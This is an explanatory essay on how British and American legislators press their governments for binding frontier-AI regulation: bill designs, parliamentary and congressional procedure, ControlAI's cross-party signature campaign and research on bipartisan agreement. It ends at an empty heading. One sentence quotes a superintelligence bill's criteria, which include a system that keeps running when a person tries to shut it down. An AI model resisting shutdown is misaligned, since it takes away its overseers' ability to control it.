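# How legislators press governments to regulate frontier AI, and when the pressure becomes law

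## What can legislators outside the government do to get a law on frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Laws often identify the models by how much computing power was used to train them. In Britain, and under US federal law, the companies still judge for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release. Since 2023, and much more since late 2024, groups of legislators from opposing parties have pressed their governments for binding regulation, meaning statutory duties that courts or a regulator can enforce with penalties.

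Most legislators who press for regulation of frontier AI are not ministers. In Britain they are mainly backbenchers (members of the House of Commons, or MPs, who hold no ministerial or opposition front-bench post) and peers (members of the unelected House of Lords). They can talk about AI freely, but getting a law passed is harder. The difficulty depends partly on how much the law would demand.

### What the law would demand

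Legislators' demands range from weak to strong, and a single bill often combines several. The weakest only require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and issue a transparency report before releasing a model, as Brookings explained in *What is California's AI safety law?*. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The state prescribes no fixed set of tests, so a company that writes a modest framework and follows it probably complies. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, and the law firm Fisher Phillips called the new approach "transparency-first" in *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*.

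Independent testing means that AI companies are not the only judges of their own systems. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models, but it has no statutory power and developers work with it voluntarily. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British regulators can neither test a system before its release nor stop the release. In the United States, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess AI companies, WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could also suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic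 risk", and without some power of that kind, an audit that found problems might change nothing.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a looser formula, a "duty of care". Under it, the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would qualify as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026, carried by Ya Libnan).

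A licensing law would make a company wait for an official to approve its model before release, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the company release it unless the secretary finds grounds to stop it. The British select committee that covers business and science came close to asking for licensing in November 2026. It wanted compulsory safety assessments, under independent scrutiny, before any high-risk system goes into use, and a new regulator that could delay or prohibit deployment, as the Society for Computers & Law reported in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee also wanted the safeguards to apply during development. A licence that covers only release would not prevent a model from causing harm during testing.

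The strongest demand is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass humans in most fields. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, proposed one in September 2026. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval for deployment. The maximum penalty would be 20 years in prison, according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A British bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel has the same aim, and the campaign group ControlAI's draft text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, sets a maximum penalty of life in prison.

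The effect of such a ban depends largely on how it defines the systems it covers. The Associated Press described the American bill as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), cited more concrete criteria from the same bill, such as the ability to speed up AI research or to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. A court could test for those criteria, but they might also cover systems that few people would call superintelligent.

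Agreement seems easier to find on weaker measures. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that disclosure and third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. The British demand is vaguer. Alex Sobel wrote of a coalition of over 125 parliamentarians behind "binding regulations on the most powerful AI", which could mean anything from incident reports to a ban.

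### Who decides what Parliament votes on

At Westminster a bill goes through the same stages in each House. The first reading is a formality. Members debate the bill's principle at second reading, and a committee then goes through the text clause by clause. The report stage allows further amendments, and the third reading is the final vote. Once the two Houses agree on the wording, the monarch gives royal assent, which is also a formality. All of this takes time in the chamber, and ministers control most of that time.

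Political scientists call the power to decide which bills a legislature debates and votes on, and when, agenda control. Standing Order No. 14 gives government business precedence at every sitting of the Commons, with few exceptions. *Who should control the parliamentary timetable?*, from the think tank Institute for Government, lists them: 13 Fridays for bills from individual MPs, 20 days for the opposition parties and 35 for debates that backbenchers choose. The government still decides when the opposition and backbench days fall, according to the Hansard Society's *What are Business of the House motions in the House of Commons*.

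MPs can take control of the Commons agenda from the government, but they rarely do. In 2019, when the UK was about to leave the European Union without an agreement, they voted twice to give members' own bills priority on days normally reserved for government business, and used the time to pass two acts intended to prevent that. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* treats the episode as an exception. Taking control required a majority of the Commons to vote against the government on procedure, which a government with a comfortable majority can usually prevent.

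A veto player is a person or body whose agreement a bill needs to become law. The term usually refers to a permanent one, such as a president or a second chamber, but Westminster's rules can temporarily give a single MP a veto. When time runs out on a Friday, a bill that MPs have not yet debated can still go forward, but only if nobody objects. In 2018 Sir Christopher Chope, a backbencher, used this rule to block a colleague's bill that would have made upskirting (taking photographs under a person's clothing without consent) a crime. The government then introduced its own legislation, which he could not hold up, and Parliament passed it.

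A campaign with little time and no support from ministers can look for a legislative vehicle, a bill already going through the legislature that members can amend to include their own proposal. In July 2019 the British government needed to pass an act quickly to postpone elections in Northern Ireland. Backbenchers added clauses on same-sex marriage and abortion there, and both changes became law with the bill.

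These rules explain why most British legislators who want an AI law concentrate on pressing their own government for one. Ministers control the parliamentary timetable and usually have the votes to pass a bill. Only ministers can propose a bill whose main purpose is to raise taxes or public spending, or move the "money resolution" that any bill involving new spending needs at committee stage. A bill creating an AI regulator would presumably need one. Backbenchers of the governing party have an advantage in pressing ministers, who depend on their votes for other government business.

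### The tools, from the cheapest up

An open letter is quick to write, but nobody has to answer it. According to an article on Mondaq, the Labour MP Darren Jones wrote one in September 2026 to the prime minister and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and urged the United Nations to intervene over superintelligence. An early day motion is more formal but hardly more forceful. An MP tables a motion for debate on no fixed day and colleagues sign it, as they would a petition, but the debate almost never happens. A written question at least gets a reply. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces one from 3 December 2025, in which the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, accepted that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and pointed to AISI's work. Such an answer is valuable in good part because campaigners can quote it to ministers later.

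Other tools require legislators to organise. An all-party group is an informal body of MPs and peers with a shared interest. It has no powers, but it gives members of different parties a reason to keep meeting, and outside organisations often do its paperwork. A select committee is an official body with a staff, and it can summon witnesses. The business and science committee took evidence from AI developers in 2026. They told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee also heard that each company applies its own threshold and judges its own compliance. The committee included this contrast in a report that listed ten weaknesses and called for a bill in the next parliamentary session. By convention the government replies to such reports, usually within two months, but it can reject their recommendations. The lawyers on Mondaq did not expect the next King's Speech, which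 opens the session and lists the government's planned bills, before late 2027.

Backbench debates get a minister to speak publicly. The standing orders published by UK Parliament (2022) reserve at least 27 of the 35 backbench days for the main Commons chamber rather than Westminster Hall. MPs can vote on a motion at the end of such a debate, but the motion does not change the law and the government may ignore it.

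Any MP or peer can try to change the law by introducing a private member's bill, and its chance of passing depends mostly on how it is introduced. At the start of each session the Commons holds a lottery, and the 20 winners get priority on the 13 Fridays set aside for these bills, about 65 hours in all. Other MPs can use the "ten minute rule", which allows a short speech at a busy time of day, or present a bill without a speech. The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)* gives results for each session from 2010 to 2024. In total, 83 of 220 lottery bills became law, compared with 27 of some 2,300 other private members' bills, including those that began in the Lords.

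| Obstacle to a private member's bill in the Commons | What it takes to get past it |
|---|---|
| Opponents talk until time runs out | 100 MPs who will stay on a Friday to vote for closing the debate |
| Time expires before any debate | Not one MP objects |
| Another member's bill occupies the committee | A wait, unless ministers allow a second committee |
| The bill involves new public spending | A money resolution, which only ministers can move |

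Government support removes most of these obstacles. Departments draft some private members' bills and hand them to lottery winners. The success rate therefore overstates what backbenchers achieve against ministers' wishes, though the published totals do not show by how much. Many members introduce a bill knowing that it will fail, to show the government a worked-out text.

An amendment to a government bill doesn't have to compete for the limited Friday time given to private members' bills, because ministers have already found time for the bill. The amendment has to fit the bill's subject, and in the Commons the Speaker chooses which amendments MPs may debate. Amendments that ministers oppose in the Commons usually fail. Sobel argued publicly for an amendment that ControlAI promoted on its page *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The group thought it could be the first to define superintelligence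 in law.

Governments lose votes fairly often in the Lords, where no party has a majority and peers can debate any relevant amendment. After a defeat, the clause goes back to the Commons, which can strike it out. Peers can then insist on it, and the text goes back and forth between the Houses in a process called ping-pong. The Data (Use and Access) Bill went through a long round of this over AI and copyright. The Commons can nearly always win, because the Parliament Acts allow it to pass most bills without the Lords after a delay of about a year, but a government that wants its bill sooner has a reason to offer a concession. A Lords defeat comes closer than any other tool on this list to making ministers bargain, though it works only on a bill they want.

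### The longer route through Congress

In the United States, any member of either chamber can introduce a bill without asking the executive for legislative time. Other members can cosponsor it to show support, but that alone doesn't advance the bill. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by November 2026, by Crowell & Moring's count. The bill next needs a committee to take it up. Obernolte and Trahan started with a 269-page draft that would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills. In the summer, the House Science Committee approved the bills it had received, Saxena reported, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act itself went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was still waiting for a hearing.

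In Washington, the leaders of the House majority, rather than the executive, decide which bills the House votes on after committee. The Senate needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate on most bills, and Democrats will have 56 from January 2027. The president can then sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. President Trump suggested in September 2026 that he would not sign new rules for AI. Any bill that has not become law when a two-year Congress ends has to start again.

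Members of Congress therefore also look for other bills to which they can attach AI measures. Their favourite is the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both backed adding restrictions on AI chip exports to the bill. A British campaign is most of the way to a law once it wins over the prime minister, but an American one needs both the president and 60 senators.

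### Attention, a promise and a law

Campaigners and reporters often treat three different results as one. Attention is the easiest of the three to get. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". In the release from 10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked AI companies to be transparent, a request they could refuse without breaking the law.

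A promise commits the government to something, but how much depends on the wording. The King's Speech of July 2024 said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models. Some 20 months later, *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, complained that there was no bill and no consultation. In October 2026 Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told ITPro in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Legislators can fairly judge any such pledge by whether it includes these three things.

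A bill can pass a vote, or even be signed, before it has any legal effect. The Institute for Government reported that Kim Leadbeater, the MP behind a private member's bill on assisted dying, found that many people thought it was law once it had passed the Commons, although it still had to get through the Lords. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, but developers had no duties under it until 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). British acts often leave the starting date to ministers, and no government has yet brought into force a 1928 act to fix the date of Easter.

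## How did more than a hundred British parliamentarians come to sign one demand?

The coalition that Alex Sobel wrote about consists of more than 125 parliamentarians who have signed the same short statement. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the statement and collected the signatures. It had no contacts in Parliament when it started, so its staff emailed legislators to ask for meetings.

### What a signatory agrees to

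In the first paragraph of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They refer to a one-sentence declaration from 2023, which the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed. Because the paragraph is accurate whether or not the risk is real, a legislator who doubts that AI could wipe out humanity can sign it honestly, and a signatory does not necessarily believe in extinction risk.

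The second paragraph opens with praise for specialised AI, for example in science and medicine, which probably makes signing easier for members who want AI investment. The signatories then assert that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". This is the boldest claim in the text, with no "could" or "might" and no accompanying definition of superintelligence.

In the third paragraph, the signatories make their demand, arguing that Britain can have the benefits of AI and limit the risks by "delivering on its promise" to bring in binding regulation on the most powerful systems. Labour made that promise in its manifesto, where it pledged to regulate "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes the passage. Labour MPs who sign are therefore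 asking for something in the manifesto they stood on, and Conservatives can use the demand to ask why the government hasn't kept its word.

The statement neither obliges signatories to vote for a bill nor sets a deadline for one, and people who want quite different laws can sign it. One signatory, the Labour peer Lord Hunt, argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* for an international agreement to pause superintelligence research. Another, Baroness Berger, interviewed in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), wanted heavy investment in Britain's own AI as well as guardrails on superintelligence. ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, which goes further than the statement it asks parliamentarians to sign. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We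 must ban it* that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat.

### From a cold email to a signature

Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians. She began by looking for members with a known interest in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. Cold emails worked better than she expected, she wrote in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). When a member didn't reply, she kept writing, because she thought success often depended on being at the top of an inbox on the right day. Members who agreed to meet got a briefing of about 45 minutes, usually from two ControlAI staff, and a request to support the statement. She also tried to leave each meeting with the name of a colleague who might be interested.

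The first supporters were the hardest to get because nobody else had signed and taking a position looked risky, as García Martínez recalled in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The list grew in step with the briefings from about ten supporters to 40 or 50. After that, supporters began to introduce her to colleagues, and members found it easier to sign alongside people they trusted. ControlAI also made use of its better-known supporters, giving the most prominent places on its website to people such as Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and the MPs Sir John Whittingdale and Anneliese Dodds, who have both served in government.

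ControlAI hoped that members who signed would next speak out, in an article or a debate, and then act in Parliament. It prepared a full draft bill with help from parliamentary lawyers, presented it to 10 Downing Street and advertised on its website for a member willing to introduce it. In September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted, according to Mondaq.

### Counting the signatures

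Most of the published figures come from an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza (a username) and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and trains volunteers in its methods. Some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer, and ControlAI commented on a draft of the evaluation. The data on the campaign came from ControlAI's annual report, website and staff, so the figures are in effect ControlAI's own. The two authors disclose all this and invite criticism, but they conclude that donors should give ControlAI more money.

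By 5 May 2026, ControlAI reported 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its staff, about three of whom worked on British parliamentary advocacy, had held more than 160 meetings. Roughly 48.5% of the members they met went on to sign. That rate excludes existing supporters and anyone who signed by email or before the meeting started. A year earlier, García Martínez had put the rate at one in three.

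Briefings don't seem to account for all the signatures. If 48.5% of 160 meetings ended in a signature, that is about 78. The other 47 or so parliamentarians presumably signed without a briefing, or before it began. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent over 10,000 constituent emails, but lgonza credits these with only five to ten signatures. Many of the rest probably came through colleagues who had already signed, as García Martínez's account suggests.

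The campaign's average speed depends on the start date. lgonza counts sixteen months from December 2024, which gives about 94 signatories a year. But García Martínez was already briefing members and asking for their support in September 2024, and counting from then gives about 75 a year. She said the message was spreading "faster and faster", which was true for a while. By May 2025 about a third of the roughly 70 members briefed had signed, so the total was probably around 25. It passed 100 that December, a gain of some 75 in seven months, but the next 25 signatures took five months.

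The latest figure, from ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page in August 2026, was "over 125", the same number Ahmed had reported in July. Either the list had nearly stopped growing since May or ControlAI had stopped updating the total.

ControlAI publishes its supporters' names, so the evaluation's totals can be partly checked. In mid-May 2026 the list had 121 entries, including a duplicate for the Labour MP Kim Johnson. Without the duplicate, it named 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of devolved legislatures. The devolved total matches the evaluation's, but the Westminster total is five lower. ControlAI may have been slow to add the newest names, or a few supporters may have preferred not to be listed.

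The evaluation overstates the share of parliamentarians who signed. lgonza puts it at about 8.9%, which requires dividing all 125 signatories by the roughly 1,400 members of the two Houses at Westminster. But 32 of the signatories sit in devolved legislatures instead, and without them the share is between 6% and 7%. The evaluation also credits ControlAI with having "spearheaded" two House of Lords debates in January 2026. García Martínez wrote only that peers raised superintelligence in two debates, and that she and her colleagues attended one by invitation.

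It is hard to know how many of the 125 would have taken a similar position anyway, as lgonza concedes. Some had followed the subject for years. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat on the list, chaired a Lords committee on AI in 2017 and 2018, well before ControlAI existed.

In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter to Google DeepMind organised by another campaign group, PauseAI. They accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before, because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without publishing details of its safety testing at the same time. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Baroness Kidron and Lord Browne of Ladyton signed both this letter and ControlAI's statement. The letter was more specific than the statement, since it concerned one company and one model. But the Seoul commitments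 were voluntary, so the letter's signatories could only ask Google to do better, whereas ControlAI's were asking their own government for a law.

### What persuaded members, and what didn't

Few of the people García Martínez briefed followed AI closely. She estimated that 80% to 85% of members were only somewhat familiar with it and mostly used chatbots for small jobs such as help with a speech. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Members were often glad to have a meeting where they could ask basic questions, particularly as several said technology firms regularly lobbied them about AI's benefits.

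By her account, relying on other people's authority worked best. If she opened by saying that AI could cause human extinction, members would want her to prove it, and she felt that a campaigner couldn't do so convincingly. Instead, she handed them the 2023 declaration and let them read the list of signatories. Some suspected that technology bosses were exaggerating the danger to attract investors. She replied that scientists had given the same warnings, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees had been willing to forfeit millions of dollars in equity to speak out.

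She brought newspaper articles, which members often asked to keep, and a poll ControlAI had run with YouGov, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. Members also usually responded well when she compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which must all meet safety standards before the public uses them, though the conversation could stray to bridges. She kept the technical detail light because members who sign need an argument they can remember and repeat to constituents and colleagues.

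Jargon made people harder to persuade, and so did their own experience of the technology. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. Others thought a country that couldn't get videos of suicides off the internet had little hope of managing something as powerful as AI. She replied that this was a reason to act before systems were released. Another member stopped her halfway through the explanation to ask what they could do about it, and after that she tried to mention practical steps much earlier.

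Staffers and MPs who saw the statement before the campaign told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and more than a hundred parliamentarians signed. García Martínez concluded that campaigners shouldn't give up a central message because a handful of people dislike it. That may be right, but the statement attributes the warning to scientists and chief executives. Parliamentarians might have refused to sign if they had been asked to make the claim in their own names.

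All this is a campaigner's recollection of her own meetings. Members who turned her down might give other reasons.

### Who is on the list

MPs made up the largest group in García Martínez's briefings, but the published list has as many peers as MPs.

| | Introductory briefings, September 2024 to February 2026 | Names on ControlAI's list, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MPs | about 59 | 44 |
| Peers | about 49 | 44 |
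| Devolved members | about 31 | 32 |

MPs seem to have been the most reluctant to sign, though the comparison is crude because some people signed without a briefing and the list covers three more months. Peers don't face voters, which may partly explain the difference. The devolved members include 16 from the Scottish Parliament, nine from the Senedd in Wales and seven from the Northern Ireland Assembly. These members make up about a quarter of the coalition, and none of them can vote at Westminster on the law it demands.

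ControlAI calls its list cross-party but doesn't give the signatories' parties. Of the 44 MPs, 25 won their seats for Labour in 2024. Five are from the Scottish National Party, and Plaid Cymru and the Greens have four each, all the MPs those two parties elected that year. Three are Conservatives, from a party that won 121 seats, and one is a Liberal Democrat, from a party that won 72. Northern Ireland's Alliance Party and Social Democratic and Labour Party have one each. None are from Reform UK. The coalition in the Commons leans left but ranges from John McDonnell, a veteran of the Labour left, to Sir Desmond Swayne on the Conservative right. Its 25 Labour MPs are far too few to threaten the majority their party won in 2024.

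Conservatives are more common among the peers who signed than among the MPs, and most of the senior figures on the list are peers. Lord Browne was a Labour defence secretary, Lord Butler of Brockwell headed the civil service, and Baroness Foster (Arlene Foster) was first minister of Northern Ireland. The bishops of Oxford and Hereford also signed. People with such careers get press attention and meetings with ministers more easily than a new MP does, but most of them no longer have any power over what legislation the government introduces.

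### Access or conviction?

ControlAI, an advocacy group, chose which parliamentarians to approach, briefed them, wrote the text and published the names of those who signed. A sceptic could fairly argue that the list shows how many parliamentarians ControlAI reached but is weak evidence of what they believe.

Some critics point to ControlAI's funding instead. Its best-known backer is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led an early investment round in Anthropic. *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), in the conservative American outlet RedState, treated his backing as a scandal and repeated a claim that ControlAI had drafted Sanders's bill in London. According to the TIME line it quoted in support, however, ControlAI wrote the British bill and "consulted on" the American one. An investor in Anthropic also seems unlikely to profit from a ban on superintelligence.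 Anthropic's chief executive favours a slower pace of development, which Miotti has publicly dismissed as useless against the threat. Members ought to know who pays for the briefings they receive, but Tallinn's support is weak evidence that ControlAI is working for the industry.

The point about access is harder to dismiss. García Martínez herself warned that parliamentarians are polite and won't tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so she paid attention to what they did afterwards, above all whether they signed. About half of those she met did not sign, so signing was probably more than a courtesy. lgonza considers the request fairly demanding, because members had to take a public position on a subject that was new to most of them.

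Even so, signing a statement takes very little effort compared with speaking out. lgonza counts 20 public statements about extinction risk from superintelligence that grew out of the briefings. If each came from a different signatory, about one in six signatories had spoken out by May 2026. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister that September to back Sobel's ban. Any of them who were on ControlAI's list had gone well beyond the statement they first signed.

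## Why do legislators from opposed parties agree on AI?

ControlAI's list includes John McDonnell and Sir Desmond Swayne, who are at opposite political ends of the Commons. Such wide agreement has four plausible explanations. AI is a new issue, so the parties have not yet taken sides. People with quite different worries can support the same demand. Voters of every party are uneasy about AI. And politicians risk little by signing a statement. Each explanation seems to account for part of the agreement, but they have different implications for how long it will last.

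### An issue without sides

Legislators usually know where their party stands on an old issue such as immigration before they read a bill, but they had no such guide to early AI bills. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. A response rate of about 2% is typical for such surveys, but the people who answered were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

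About 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties also had similar views on how serious the risks were in general, but they disagreed about the police, the armed forces and the role of government.

| Legislators' views, 2021–22 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
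| Would support a law on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to lighter oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in the automation of work | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

In 2019 an Idaho Republican proposed a bill on the software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. His first version required proof that the software was free from bias, but opponents disputed that there was any racial bias. He dropped that requirement but kept one that opened the software to public inspection, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. Two years later a Colorado bill on insurers' use of AI focused on discrimination, and it passed on a party-line vote.

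Novelty seems to help legislators from opposed parties agree when the problem itself is new, such as a "black box" that nobody can inspect. It helps much less when AI worsens an old dispute. A bill's backers may therefore place it in whichever policy field has the least damaging disputes, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Colorado's 2022 bill on facial recognition covered schools as well as the police, and it won over some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill. Superintelligence is a very new political problem, which may be why ControlAI's demand attracts support across parties more easily than a bill on biased hiring software would. If so, the advantage will fade as the parties settle on their positions.

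### Different reasons for the same demand

A trade body protecting its revenue and a civil liberties group both supported the Idaho bill. The American Bail Coalition represents companies that insure bail, and software that gets more defendants released without bail threatens their business. The coalition's director was central to drafting the bill. The American Civil Liberties Union testified about a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and its testimony interested legislators who had previously opposed the bill.

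ControlAI's British signatories have a similar range of motives, though commercial ones are less common. Baroness Berger talks about national security, and the two bishops on the list presumably have moral or religious concerns. The statement is worded loosely enough that members who worry mainly about children, jobs, musicians' copyright or the power of large companies could sign it too. Motives are also mixed in American politics, and the consultancy Penta titled its survey of the polling *Both parties agree on AI, just not why*.

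Mixed motives make a coalition easier to build but also easier to divide. A government could, for instance, satisfy the members who joined over copyright by making a concession on it, without doing anything about frontier models. The differences also become clear when someone has to draft the legislation, because protecting musicians and preventing a catastrophe require different laws.

### What voters think, and how much they care

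Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants much stricter rules, reported after the November 2026 midterm elections that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, would keep AI safety rules even if these slowed development. He also reported that 67% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He doesn't name the pollsters. The question about safety rules at least included a drawback, so it is a better test of support than asking people only whether they favor safety.

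The parties differ only modestly on other questions too. Penta, citing the AI Policy Institute, puts the gap at 12 percentage points on requiring a safety review before new models are released. The gap is 13 points on trust in the government to regulate AI and 14 on worry about losing one's own job.

The 87% support for proof of safety in ControlAI's YouGov poll is for the British public as a whole, but it limits how far the parties' supporters can differ. Only 13% did not agree. Even if they all supported the same party, most of that party's supporters must have agreed if they made up more than 26% of the sample. A smaller party could be an exception. The question also included no trade-off, and few people would say they wanted unproven systems.

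Voters can agree in polls that AI should be regulated and still choose candidates for other reasons, so a legislator who does nothing about it may lose few votes. That depends on the issue's salience, meaning how much it matters to people when they vote. According to Wiblin, AI was not among the top three issues in the midterms, though he thought it might have come fourth or fifth.

Worry does not always lead to action. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes a test in which the political scientists Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Some of the emails included an extra paragraph on the threat to the reader's food supply or health. These readers moved towards the environmental position, but they signed fewer petitions than people who got the ordinary email, by 15% for the food message and 13% for the health one. Levine and Kline thought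 that frightened people became less generous with their time and money. Warnings about extinction from AI might have the same effect, though AI could differ from climate change.

Public opinion probably makes it safe for members to sign. It doesn't explain why busy people bother.

### How much the low cost explains

If legislators agree mainly because agreeing requires little of them, support should shrink as the demands get tougher, as it did in Illinois. Both parties backed a 2019 law that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. Under a 2021 amendment, employers that relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person would have to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

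Jacobson and colleagues suspect that much early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted a notice requirement because it implied approval of the technology and kept stricter rules away, while Democrats may have seen it as a first step towards those rules.

Colorado's facial recognition law is one exception to the pattern. It paused purchases by police and schools, which is much stricter than requiring a notice, and some Republicans still supported it. Six academics gave evidence for the bill, and an association of police chiefs favoured a pause. The only witnesses against it came from the security industry and Clearview AI, which makes the technology. Support from credible experts and disagreement among users seem to have offset the bill's greater burden.

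In Britain, 93 Westminster members had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister for an outright ban on superintelligence that September. If members had signed the statement only because it was mild, one would expect a larger drop. But the two groups may not be all the same people, and writing to the prime minister is easy too. Neither number shows how many would vote against their party.

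### Whom a briefing helps

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would seem wasteful if their purpose were to change minds or buy votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists are usually giving these legislators information and labour to help them do more of what they already wanted to do.

In their model, a legislator has a limited stock of "effort", which includes staff time, expertise and her own hours. She divides it between the lobbyist's issue and everything else she cares about. The limit is a downward-sloping line on a graph with progress on the lobbyist's issue on one axis and progress on other issues on the other. Her preferences determine which point on the line she chooses. A subsidy moves the line rather than changing her preferences, as persuasion would.

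How much a lobbyist's help increases a legislator's work on AI depends on the kind of help. Suppose a legislator has ten hours a week and gives two of them to AI. If a lobbyist saves her five hours by writing a speech she had planned anyway, she may divide those hours as she divides the rest, so AI gets only one of them. Hall and Deardorff call this a simple grant. They think lobbying is more often like a matching grant, in which the help is useful only if the legislator contributes something herself. If the lobbyist adds an hour of work for every hour she spends on AI, her two hours produce four hours of work. Each hour she spends on AI now achieves more, so she has a reason to spend more time on it.

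Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, particularly influential ones such as committee leaders. Lobbyists should seldom approach undecided members, who might waste the help, and should never approach opponents. Groups with no money or votes to offer should still get meetings, because their research is useful. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try persuasion mainly when a legislator's views are weak, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt.

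ControlAI's early work doesn't fit Hall and Deardorff's model well. Its staff sent cold emails to members who mostly knew little about AI, and no vote was coming. The model implies that most of the resulting meetings should have achieved little, yet about half of the members briefed signed. The newness of the issue may explain this, since the model assumes that lobbyists can usually tell who their allies are, and many members had no position on AI. It is also much easier to persuade someone who has no opinion than to change an opinion they already hold.

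The theory better explains what happened afterwards. ControlAI drafted the bill that Alex Sobel introduced, an almost pure case of subsidy. A backbencher with a small staff would have struggled to produce it alone, and peers with no staff should gain even more from such help. Hall and Miler later applied the idea to American legislators who challenge government agencies, which is closer to what British members do when they press ministers. Briefings are therefore likely to be most valuable to members who are already sympathetic and willing to do some work. A campaign that measures its success by signatures may spend too much time on people who will never do any work.

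Hall and Deardorff also saw a problem for democracy in these subsidies. A subsidy doesn't corrupt a legislator, because she is following her own convictions, but it leads her to spend more time on causes that can pay for research and drafting than on causes that can't. This applies to a campaign against superintelligence as much as to an AI company.

### Experiments on real legislators

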